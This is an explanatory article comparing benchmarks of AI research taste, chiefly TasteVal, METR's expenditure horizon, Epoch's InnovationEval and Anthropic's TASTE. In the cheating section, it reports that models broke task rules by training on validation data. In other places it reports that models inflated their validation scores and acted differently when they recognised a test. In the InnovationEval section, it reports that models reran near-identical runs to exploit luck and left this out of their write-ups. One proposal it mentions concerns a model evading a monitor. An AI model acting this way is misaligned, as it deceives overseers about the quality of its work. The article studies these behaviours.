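Three runs of Opus 5.5 would cost about $850, still less than a tenth of one expert attempt. They would also make the comparison fairer, because the expert baseline is the best of about three attempts. But three runs use 120 GPU hours, so repeating runs is a poor way to improve a result when GPUs are the bottleneck.

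An expert's $9,123 would pay for 32 runs, but these are unlikely to produce 32 times the progress of one run, or even steady gains. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model of research. An agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, like a person who can reach only the lower branches of a tree. The first run finds most of these improvements, so later runs add little. People can find improvements the agent can't, so they may be slower and more expensive at first but keep making progress after the agent has run out.

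### When is a person better value?

If METR's picture is right, there should be a level of spending at which people overtake an agent, which METR calls the agent's *expenditure horizon*. To find it, you plot the improvement made by the agent and by people against the money each has spent, including on experiments, and look for the point where the people's line rises above the agent's.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contributors have since 2024 been cutting the time it takes to train a small language model. It used interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates to estimate that a further 1% improvement would take a person about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when checked again, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 had a horizon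 of $3,300, which means that Opus 4.8 and a person would each improve the training time by about 1.3% for that amount.

These figures depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement is estimated to cost when people do the work. If it cost $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR's setup was also expensive. Agents had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, compared with about 35% for Opus 5.5 in TasteVal. METR expects that a more efficient setup would lower the cost without changing the horizon dramatically.

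On TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending for four tasks and found no point where the lines for Opus 5.5 and the best expert cross. The model consistently did better at lower cost, so its expenditure horizon is not well defined within the budgets they observed. The two lines cover very different amounts of money. $282 buys little more than two hours of an expert's time, hardly enough to plan a first experiment. The other end of the plot is more telling, because the expert has spent thousands of dollars by then and still hasn't matched the model's result.

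Experts could still overtake the model at higher spending if they kept improving beyond 40 GPU hours and the model didn't. The four tasks not plotted might also look different, since results vary so much between tasks.

Both studies tested Opus 4.8, which allows a rough comparison. In TasteVal, the experts needed about 84% of their GPU budget to match its final score. If they spent at an even rate throughout the attempt, matching it cost them about $7,700, compared with about $290 for the model. Even if a larger budget would not have improved Opus 4.8's score, its horizon on these tasks would be about $7,700, more than twice METR's estimate for NanoGPT.

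One plausible reason for the difference is that TasteVal's problems are new, while the speedrun's 38 contributors had already made some of the easy improvements before METR's agents started. Opus 5.5 might also do better on the speedrun than Opus 4.8 did. The Decoder notes that METR's study doesn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic advertises Opus 5 as wasting less effort on dead ends, which would directly affect its horizon.

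## How do the models work, and where do experts still do better?

Opus 5.5 gets more out of a GPU hour than the experts do, but Jaffe and Sherburn concluded from reading transcripts of human and model runs that models are worse at deciding whether a result means anything. They don't say how many transcripts they read, and they mostly compare the strongest human runs with Fable 5.1, so their observations are weaker evidence than the scores and may not apply to Opus 5.5.

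### Telling a gain from luck

Training a model twice rarely gives exactly the same score, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random. Both depend on a number called the seed. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between seeds in their first experiment, then ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

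*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares the experts' precaution to measuring the same object twice to check the ruler's precision. Anyone who compares two single runs without this precaution is assuming that the measurements are perfectly precise.

Suppose that in the nine-language task, Ben's selection of text has an average loss of 4.00, and luck moves each run up or down by about 0.03 (the standard deviation). Ben tries ten changes to the spam filter, none of which affects the average loss. The luckiest of the ten will score about 3.95 on average. Ben concludes that this change lowered the loss by 0.05, and keeps it. Next he tries a change that really does lower the average loss by 0.03. It typically scores 3.97, which is worse than 3.95, so he rejects it about two times in three. Every report Ben read was accurate, but he has kept a useless change and probably rejected a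 useful one.

Ana starts by running the unchanged selection four times, shuffling the pages differently each time because this task's training script has a fixed seed. Her scores range from 3.97 to 4.03, so she wouldn't trust a gain of 0.05 from one run. But the four runs took eight GPU hours, a fifth of the budget, and she would also ignore a real gain of 0.03 unless she repeated that experiment too. Skipping the repeats is therefore sometimes a reasonable risk.

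Noise of this size is common. In tests of coding agents, *SERA* (2026) found a median standard deviation of 1.2% between seeds, while the improvements reported in this field are usually 1 to 3%. Changing the seed sometimes changed which method looked best. Ana can't look up the right figure for her own task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against using an estimate from another setup, because the variation depends on the combination of model, tasks and scoring.

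Instead of repeating every experiment, the research agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures the noise on an unchanged baseline and later re-runs only its few best results. It uses new seeds for the re-runs because a result may have reached the top through a lucky seed. The software prevents the agent from skipping these steps. A TasteVal scaffold could enforce the same steps, so this advantage of the experts might be fairly easy to remove.

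### Bundling and cancelling

The experts usually tested one change per experiment, while Fable 5.1 tends to put several training runs into one, for example training on the same selection of text at five learning rates. This saves wall-clock time because the Coder can prepare everything at once, but five two-hour runs commit ten GPU hours. If the first run shows that the selection is poor, the other four will probably be wasted unless the Researcher cancels the experiment.

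Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.62 experiments per run on average, typically because of a bug and not because the idea looked bad. Experts averaged 5.38 in the attempts that set the expert baseline. They also ran more experiments, but they still cancelled a larger share of those that got past the monitor, about one in eight, compared with about one in 15 for Opus 5.5 and about one in 38 for Fable 5.1.

The experts may have cancelled some experiments to correct their own unclear descriptions, which were also the reason most of their rejected proposals were turned down. A Researcher can evidently do well without cancelling much, since GPT-6 Astra cancelled only one experiment in every seven runs and scored nearly as high as Fable 5.1.

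Giving the model direct control of the code doesn't seem to make it more careful. When Opus 4.8 worked as both Researcher and Coder, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation scores.

### Improvement late in a run

Newer models are better at using the whole budget. After 30 GPU hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved the test score of their selected submission, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often got little further than their first working solution and spent the remaining time adjusting its settings.

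The comparison probably understates the difference, because Fable 5.1 had better results by hour 30 and further gains were harder to find. But the percentages count any improvement, including small ones that could be luck. More than half of Fable 5.1's runs also gained nothing from the last quarter of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn don't report this figure for the experts.

### Choosing the official submission

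A Researcher that ignores noise risks choosing the wrong official submission, because a submission can get a high validation score by luck. This problem has hurt agents' results in MLE-bench. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), earlier work found that choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would raise agents' medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

*AIRA_2* gives two reasons. Agents sometimes inflate the validation scores they report, and they use the same validation data both to guide their search and to make the final choice. TasteVal largely prevents the first by having the Coder run a fixed scoring script, but the second still applies.

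The strongest models nevertheless chose well. Even a Researcher with perfect judgement wouldn't always pick the submission with the best test score. If ten submissions are equally good, one will have the best test score by luck, and the Researcher can't know which. The expected shortfall also tends to grow with the number of submissions.

The results for weak models leave out the weakest, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because Jaffe and Sherburn dropped every model that marked an official submission in fewer than 30 runs. They also plot only models, so it isn't clear whether the experts chose better.

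TasteVal may make this choice easier than it is in ordinary research, because the same script scores every submission on the same validation data. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that the problem grows with the number of different validation methods an agent uses rather than the number of submissions.

### Predicting results before running experiments

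A Researcher that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. If Ana is confident that a stricter filter will hurt the Zulu score, she can skip the test and use the two GPU hours for a question she can't answer in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore tested the ability to predict results separately.

TasteVal took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four of the tasks, including experiments that people had proposed. It kept only experiments that the Coder had carried out successfully and whose descriptions made sense without the earlier ones. Each model read the task, the experiment's description, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments from the same run, then predicted the experiment's validation score.

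An error of 0.02 may be large in one run and trivial in another, so the test compares it with how much the scores had been moving:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores

Suppose a run's first three losses were 4.20, 4.10 and 4.04. The changes between them were 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If the model predicts 4.00 for the next experiment and the result is 3.98, its scaled error is 0.02/0.08, or 0.25. Predicting no change from 4.04 would have given 0.75. A scaled error above 2 counts as 2, so a few very bad predictions can't dominate the average.

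Two simple rules show how well one can predict a score without understanding the experiment. Always predicting the run's most recent score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting its best score so far gives 0.561. The second rule probably does better because researchers tend to return to their best version after a failure.

Even a forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would make some errors, because individual results vary by chance. To estimate the size of these errors, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds, which gave an error of about 0.211. The lowest achievable error is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out the different ways the Coder might carry out the same description.

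The best models have an error of roughly 0.41, about halfway from 0.608 to 0.211, or about 43% of the way if measured from the harder rule's 0.561. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted curve continues, the error will fall to about 0.25, 90% of the way from 0.608 to 0.211, by October 2030 (95% confidence interval October 2029 to December 2031). The date is less certain than the interval suggests because the curve's shape and end point are assumptions.

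This improvement is much more gradual than the recent growth in the compute multiplier, so better prediction may explain only part of that growth. Still, a small gain in accuracy could save many GPU hours. The test has no human results, so it can't show whether the experts, who handle noise better, also predict better.

The noise floor also helps explain how Fable 5.1 could do so well while rarely repeating an experiment. On these four tasks, luck typically moves a score by about a fifth of the average change between earlier experiments, so a large early gain is probably real even if it was measured only once. Later gains are smaller, and luck accounts for a larger share of them. The experts' habit of repeating experiments would help more in research with noisier results than it does in TasteVal.

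### How useful are imperfect predictions?

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models' predictions on 269 ideas for improving or worsening solutions to eight MLE-bench tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Some of the remaining variation may be noise, because each idea was run only once.

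This is already accurate enough to save computing. Under a simple statistical model, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would on average beat an average idea by 70% as much as the best idea would. For Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, the figure is 36%. Testing 16 ideas at two GPU hours each would take 32 GPU hours, while testing only the top-ranked idea would take two.

All five models underestimated large changes, so a Researcher may skip an idea with a surprising result. In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to propose a change that would make a dog-breed classifier worse, and it suggested a much stronger penalty on large parameter values. Opus 5.5 predicted a clear decline, but the classifier improved by almost as much as it was predicted to decline.

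Models predict much better when they can see the results of similar experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains. For one small language model, raising the predictor's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving the predictor records of 320 earlier experiments raised the correlation to 0.89, even at low effort.

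Those 320 records represent about 5,700 GPU hours, or more than 140 TasteVal budgets, so no Researcher could collect as many during a run. But a company could supply such records from its archive. Records from other language models also helped, though less. TasteVal may therefore understate how well a model would choose experiments at a company that has kept its old results.

### Did any of the models cheat?

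Models can reward hack, which means getting a high score by breaking the rules or exploiting the scoring instead of solving the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn's audit flagged no official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its maximum setting, and none from the experts in the baseline. The leading models' scores therefore don't appear to depend on cheating.

The audit flagged other models for breaking the rules, in 10% of runs by Kimi K2.5, 8% by GPT-5.4 and 4% by Opus 5.0 at its medium setting. In a third of all invalid submissions, the model had trained on the validation data, which every task forbids. This could be deliberate cheating or a misreading of the rules. A run with no valid submission left gets the score of the naive baseline.

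The four leading models showed no cases of cheating in roughly 180 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the lack of cheating partly to carefully written prompts and to tasks that leave few opportunities for it. The separate Coder may help too, because a Researcher would have to describe any cheat to a monitor and then to another model instructed to follow the rules. But even when Opus 4.8 wrote its own code, only one of its 48 scored submissions broke a rule.

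A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more strictly than it would elsewhere. Jaffe and Sherburn checked for this in 16 runs by Fable 5.1 and 16 by GPT-6 Astra, using Fable 5.1 to do most of the reading of those runs. In about half of its own runs, Fable 5.1 mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" other than the task's scoring script. When a rule was unclear, it often chose the strictest interpretation. In one run it was wary of a modest gain that might get it disqualified, and in another it said that "every participant" would run into the same problem.

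GPT-6 Astra wrote nothing to suggest it recognised that it was being tested. This is weak evidence that it didn't, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

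## Does TasteVal measure taste, or skill at improving a given score?

On the day TasteVal came out, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that it measures metric optimisation, or skill at improving a score somebody else chose. David Pfau, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the definition of taste. Neil Chowdhury praised the benchmark. He knows this kind of work well but is hardly neutral, because he wrote MLE-bench with Jaffe, Sherburn and nine others.

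Hadfield-Menell's complaint also applies to other tests. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a blog post about a different study, argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and that good results on these tests have led to premature talk of self-improving AI.

This describes the tasks accurately. A Researcher working on the nine-language problem never has to ask whether average loss was the right thing to measure. But improving a score can take a lot of judgement or very little. Someone with unlimited compute could do quite well by trying one change after another and keeping whatever helped, but this works badly with only 40 GPU hours. GPT-4 proposed an average of 85 experiments per run and has a compute multiplier of 0.03, while Opus 5.5 proposed only 24 and has a multiplier of 2.3. A high multiplier depends on choosing experiments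 well, which most researchers would call part of taste.

It could still be a limited kind of choosing. Someone who had read every paper on filtering web text might do very well at the nine-language task by combining the best published methods, without any original ideas. AI companies need a lot of work like that, but they also occasionally need a new method, and a model that is excellent at combining published methods could still be useless at inventing new ones.

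### Known methods, well combined

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in the models' work by sorting 540 official submissions into four classes. The examples in the table are invented to show what each class might look like in the nine-language task. The last column gives results for the human experts' submissions.

| Class | Meaning | Possible example | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | A public web-text filter, with the best of five learning rates | 20% |
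| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way, each essentially as published | That filter, a published method of ranking pages and a published way of ordering them | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published part | A ranking method rebuilt to allow for how often Zulu pages will repeat | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural part that doesn't exist in the literature | A way of choosing text unlike any that researchers have published | 0% |

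The 540 submissions came from 18 models, with 30 from each, split equally among the model's worst, middling and best runs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are missing because they almost never chose an official submission. Claude Fable 5.0 labelled each submission, with web access and up to 100 steps to search for earlier work.

It labelled none of them Invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also had about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of runs labelled, including failed and rejected ones, in case a model had tried something new and then dropped it. None of those was labelled Invented either.

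This supports Hadfield-Menell's point, which Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept. They attribute progress on TasteVal mainly to what they call shallow and moderate optimisation, meaning better tuning of settings and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. They add that the strongest submissions didn't borrow from other fields in any surprising way.

The results are evidence against a simpler version of the objection, that the models only adjust settings. In runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, most submissions were Tuned, while from 0.5 upwards most were Composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one Modified submission in 30. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so this doesn't prove that combining methods raised their scores, but the better runs clearly involved more than a search for the right learning rate.

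The experts invented nothing either, and only about two of their submissions were even Modified. This probably doesn't mean that experienced researchers in the field have no taste. It could be chance, since a group that invented something one time in ten would still invent nothing in 24 attempts about 8% of the time. But the more likely explanation is that TasteVal gives nobody much reason to invent. Each task must allow an expert to far exceed the naive baseline within 40 GPU hours on one chip, which favours problems where known methods can bring large gains. A new method usually fails at first and needs several rounds of fixes, so a Researcher with good judgement would probably not try one with so little compute.

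The labelling may also have been too strict to recognize a new method. A model with web access and 100 steps can find some precedent for most ideas, including many that researchers now regard as breakthroughs. Jaffe and Sherburn don't report testing the labeller on methods that everyone agrees were new when they appeared. If it labelled those Composed too, we could conclude very little from the zero.

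A better test of invention is a problem where people are known to have found something new. Epoch AI built such a test, InnovationEval, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours, 75 times TasteVal's budget, to develop a new technique for post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned from raw text. They had no internet access and had to beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

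GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that luck would make their methods look better, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out.

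So a model can have a clear score to improve and plenty of compute, and still not find the key idea. But the comparison is hard on the models, because Epoch picked a paper that had succeeded, and many researchers with the same budget would presumably have found nothing worth publishing. The test also requires coding. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't match its result, and Fable 5.1 began to implement the paper's method but abandoned it after several bad results.

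InnovationEval also does not show that a model can beat experts at known methods but fail at new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol is well below the experts on TasteVal too, with a multiplier of 0.59, and Fable 5 has no TasteVal score. The models that beat the experts on TasteVal, such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were the ones that could probably already recall the answer to Epoch's problem.

### Hiding the score

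If TasteVal measured only the ability to follow a score, models should do very badly without one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on modified versions of four tasks. The Researcher gets no validation data, validation scores or scoring function. The task description mentions a hidden score but doesn't explain how it works. Two models attempted each version six times.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden | Share kept |
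|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

With the score hidden, both models seem to have lost at least half their efficiency. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, since both intervals for the share of efficiency kept include 100%. The two drops also aren't fully independent evidence, because both models worked on the same four tasks. Still, it would be surprising if hiding the score did no harm, and a loss of about half is the best estimate. The final results may have suffered much less than efficiency did, since learning curves flatten late in a run.

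The experts never attempted the hidden-score versions, so the 0.54 compares a model working without a score with people who had one. Jaffe and Sherburn treat it as a lower bound. If hiding the score had made the experts 46% less efficient, Opus 5.0 would have equalled them. If it had hardly affected them, Opus 5.0 would be far behind, and TasteVal's main result would depend heavily on having a clean score. If even one expert per task attempted the hidden-score versions, the results would give some idea of which is closer to the truth.

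When the models had no score, they built their own evaluation set in almost every run. This behavior is at least as informative as the numbers. The nine-language task shows why the choice of evaluation set matters, though nobody has tried that task without a score. A Researcher could set aside some pages from the pool and measure the loss on those, but the pool is full of cookie notices and spam, so this would reward a model for predicting them. A better Researcher would guess that the hidden test uses clean text and find some.

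Opus 4.5 mostly split its evaluation sets off from its training data, and these sets often predicted the test score poorly. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 5.0 was better at working out what would make a good measure, which is much closer to what people usually mean by research taste than lowering a given number is.

Hiding the score didn't narrow the gap between the two models. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about 9.5 times as efficient with it hidden. If recent progress had come only from getting better at improving a visible score, the gap should have shrunk. But a comparison of two models on four tasks could easily miss a twofold difference, so this is weak evidence that the three-month doubling time would hold without a visible score.

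These versions are still tidier than much real research. The Researcher knows what the problem is and that a fixed score exists, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the descriptions clear enough that luck wouldn't decide the outcome. They rated the ordinary tasks on METR's 16 "messiness" factors, which cover ways real work is less orderly than a test. TasteVal's tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. They note that they did the ratings themselves, and that the factors their tasks lack, such as coordinating with others in real time, are among the most important in frontier research.

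### One agent instead of two

TasteVal separates the Researcher from the Coder to isolate taste, but this could distort the measurement. A researcher who writes the code can notice and follow up odd values in the data and warnings in the logs, but TasteVal's Researcher sees only what the Coder reports. If good judgement depends on such details, the benchmark would understate how good a model's judgement is.

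Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had Opus 4.8 attempt all eight tasks as a single agent, six times each, with the same budgets. It wrote and ran its own code and could read the scoring function, but it still saw only validation scores. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.80), compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. Dividing the Coder result by the single-agent result gives a ratio of 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. Working through the Coder could therefore have made Opus 4.8 anywhere from about 30% less efficient to about 67% more efficient, but the central estimate is almost no effect.

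The single agent ran at maximum reasoning effort throughout, while the Coder in the main experiment ran at a lower setting. This difference should have favoured the single agent, which makes it a little more surprising that it didn't do better.

The single agent was also cheaper, with AI charges averaging $101 per run, compared with $190 for the Researcher, Coder and other agents together. Adding $100 of GPU time to each brings the totals to $201 and $290. A company that wanted results and didn't need to measure taste would have little reason to copy TasteVal's arrangement.

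If Opus 4.8 scores the same whether or not it writes its own code, an ordinary end-to-end test on these eight tasks would have given it about the same score. Using a separate Coder matters much more for older models, whose own coding would have held them back. GPT-4, for example, could never have written the programs that the Coder wrote for it. A comparison that goes back to 2023 therefore needs the fixed Coder, though one limited to next year's leading models may not.

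Jaffe and Sherburn tried this only with Opus 4.8, which had an equally capable Coder. A stronger model such as Opus 5.5 has to rely on a weaker Coder and might do better writing its own code. If so, TasteVal would understate the best models' results, and the gap would grow with each new generation as long as the Coder stayed the same.

### Problems chosen by someone else

The definition of taste matters because people quote the result without it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes TasteVal as being about AI's "ability to self-direct research". TasteVal's Researchers do direct their own experiments, but someone else has chosen the problem, collected the data and decided what counts as success. Jaffe and Sherburn state clearly that they measure only the experimental part of taste, but their shorter description of a Researcher with "2x the taste" of the baseline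 is easier to remember.

The missing part would matter less if it improved as fast as the rest. Hall and Myers give some reason to doubt that. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates and AI models compared the proposals with condensed papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which was which. The graders judged GPT-4's study designs better than Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten him on design. TasteVal's break came at about the same time, in a completely different field. But the graders mostly found the models' research questions less valuable than Snyder's.

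Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so a design that impressed the graders might have failed in practice. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were valuable, so it is hard to tell how far behind the models are, or even whether the graders were measuring anything stable.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a different weakness. They had six models write research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. By this measure, an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. Together with Hall and Myers's results, these findings suggest that the models' weak point depends on the field and on how it is measured, so it would be too simple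 to say that models can design experiments but can't choose problems.

METR has also begun testing judgement more directly. In November it published an update on the abilities of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and how, and TasteVal's authors make those decisions before the Researcher starts.

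The two abilities may develop at different speeds because of how models are trained. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, works best when a computer can check the answer. A company could train a model on thousands of problems like TasteVal's and score every attempt automatically. Scoring a model's choice of a new research direction is much harder, because the research may take months or years to produce results.

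### Which way the errors run

Jaffe and Sherburn divide TasteVal's limitations into those that mainly affect the level (how a model's compute multiplier compares with the experts') and those that mainly affect the trend (how fast the multiplier grows). In the table, "too high" means that TasteVal probably overstates how efficient models are in real AI research, and "too fast" means that it probably overstates how quickly their taste in that research is improving.

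| Limitation | Mainly affects | Reported figure is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring is quick and reliable, and one GPU is enough | Level | Too high |
| The Researcher gets a clean score and needn't coordinate with anyone | Level | Too high |
| Jaffe and Sherburn did little to optimise the scaffolds or the Coder | Level | Too low |
| A model's run costs far less than an expert's attempt | Level | Too low |
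| Researchers don't choose the problem | Trend | Too fast |
| Progress so far has come from known methods | Trend | Too fast |
| Experiments run one at a time | Trend | Too slow |
| AI companies may not yet train models for experimental taste | Trend | Too slow |

The measured level could be too high or too low, and only some of the possible errors have been roughly estimated. If hiding the score halved Opus 5.5's efficiency, as it seems to have done for Opus 5.0, and did not affect the experts, its multiplier would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1. Extra thinking time made Opus 5.0 an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, and a similar gain for Opus 5.5 would offset part of that drop. Nobody has measured the effect of needing a thousand GPUs instead of one, or of waiting three weeks for a result. These seem to be the most serious gaps, because choosing experiments well matters most when each one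 is slow and expensive.

Models' reliance on known methods is probably the greatest concern for the trend. A model that keeps getting better at combining published ideas will eventually have tried most of the useful combinations for a given problem. Progress could then slow unless models also learned to produce new ideas. Scores on the tasks can go well above the experts', so this slowdown may not show up for several generations of models.

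The effect of running experiments one at a time is more speculative. Jaffe and Sherburn think the ability to use many GPUs at once is probably growing faster than the ability they measured, but they have no data on this.

Their list of limitations omits two that concern the benchmark's independence. One is that they wrote all the tasks themselves and keep them private. Their choice of tasks could raise or lower the scores. They discarded tasks that AI agents already did too well in early trials, which makes models look worse than they would on an unfiltered selection. They also needed problems that fit on one chip and can be scored automatically, which probably makes models look better. The trend in scores should be less affected, because every model faces the same eight tasks. An outside group could check much of this without leaking the tasks, by reviewing them confidentially or by writing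 eight new ones to the same criteria.

The other is the number of jobs done by Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 fills every supporting role during a run. Fable 5.0 labelled the novelty of the submissions, and an auditor built on Opus 5.5 looked for rule violations, including in Opus 5.5's own runs. Jaffe and Sherburn manually confirm every submission that the auditor flags. This protects models from false accusations but doesn't catch violations the auditor missed. If an Opus 5.5 Researcher mistakes a forbidden shortcut for a legitimate one, an auditor built on the same model might well make the same mistake.

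There is no clear sign that this happened. The auditor found nothing wrong with GPT-6 Astra's official submissions either, and it flagged some by Claude models. Any favouritism towards Claude would raise the scores of Anthropic's models and, since few of the early models are Anthropic's, make progress look faster than it is. Rerunning a few models with a Coder and an auditor from another company would test for both effects. At about $300 per run, this would be one of the cheaper improvements.

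## How does TasteVal differ from Anthropic's TASTE and other tests of research judgement?

TasteVal and Anthropic's TASTE are both meant to measure research taste, but the best models beat experts on TasteVal, while no model comes close to experts on TASTE. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ. In TASTE, a model picks which of two written proposals for AI safety research it thinks an experienced researcher preferred, and it never runs an experiment.

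### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question might have led to each proposal. One question came from an imagined team whose defences did well on benchmarks but failed against new attacks. They then discarded weak questions and added some of their own, which left 45. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI models, reduced these to three per question, or 135 in total. One of the 135 was a plan to test whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system after seeing records of its own earlier encounters with it.

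Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, then judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three and scored every proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to judge each proposal alone and another four to discuss it.

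When researchers first scored the proposals, they agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

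To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if it passed three filters:

1. One researcher scored both proposals and had strong confidence in both judgements after the discussion.
2. That researcher's two scores differ by at least 2 points.
3. Neither proposal appears in more than 10 pairs.

This left 92 pairs, built from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the confident researcher's preference. The filters don't require anyone else to agree, but the first two raise agreement a lot. Among proposals for the same question, agreement was 68% for confident judgements after discussion, and 83% when the scores also had to differ by 2 points, though the second figure comes from only 18 comparisons.

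A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. TASTE therefore partly measures how well a model can guess what one person likes.

### How well people do

Most pairs combine proposals for two different questions, and often nobody else had scored both, so Baig and colleagues had to estimate how often other researchers would agree. Suppose Carla gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. Dan scored only A and gave it a 3, while Eve scored only B and gave it a 2. Neither had discussed the proposals with Carla. This counts as agreement because A got the higher score again. Baig and colleagues did this once for every pair, left out ties, and found 77% agreement on 85 pairs.

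If Dan is a harsh marker and Eve a generous one, the method can record a disagreement where none exists, so 77% may be slightly too low. On the 50 pairs where another researcher did score both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. The 77% estimate also depends on which pairs the third filter happened to remove, and other ways of applying that filter gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

Four proposals appear ten times each. Removing them leaves 52 pairs, on which people agree about 70% of the time and Fable 5 scores 62%. This narrows the gap between people and Fable 5 from 17 points to 8.

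The human figure also comes from people who had just discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models did not do. Before the discussion, confident researchers whose scores differed by at least 2 points agreed with others only 59% of the time on proposals for different questions, about the same as the best model. So it is fair to say that models trail researchers who have discussed the proposals, but there is little evidence that they trail a researcher reading alone.

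### How well models do

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs. The models averaged 52%, with scores from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Fable 5), and the confidence interval for each score is about 10 points either way. These results look a lot like guessing. If the models had tossed a coin for each pair, you would expect an average of 50% and a best score of about 60%.

Fable 5 probably did better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both versions. TASTE can't really show which of the other 18 models have better judgement.

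Part of the problem is that models give too much weight to the question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to judge the proposals on their merits, not on how well they answered the question. On the 18 pairs that share a question, Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time, which is below chance. With the question hidden, it reached 47%. Across five leading models, hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. But these pairs make up only a fifth of the benchmark, so this would add about three points to a model's total.

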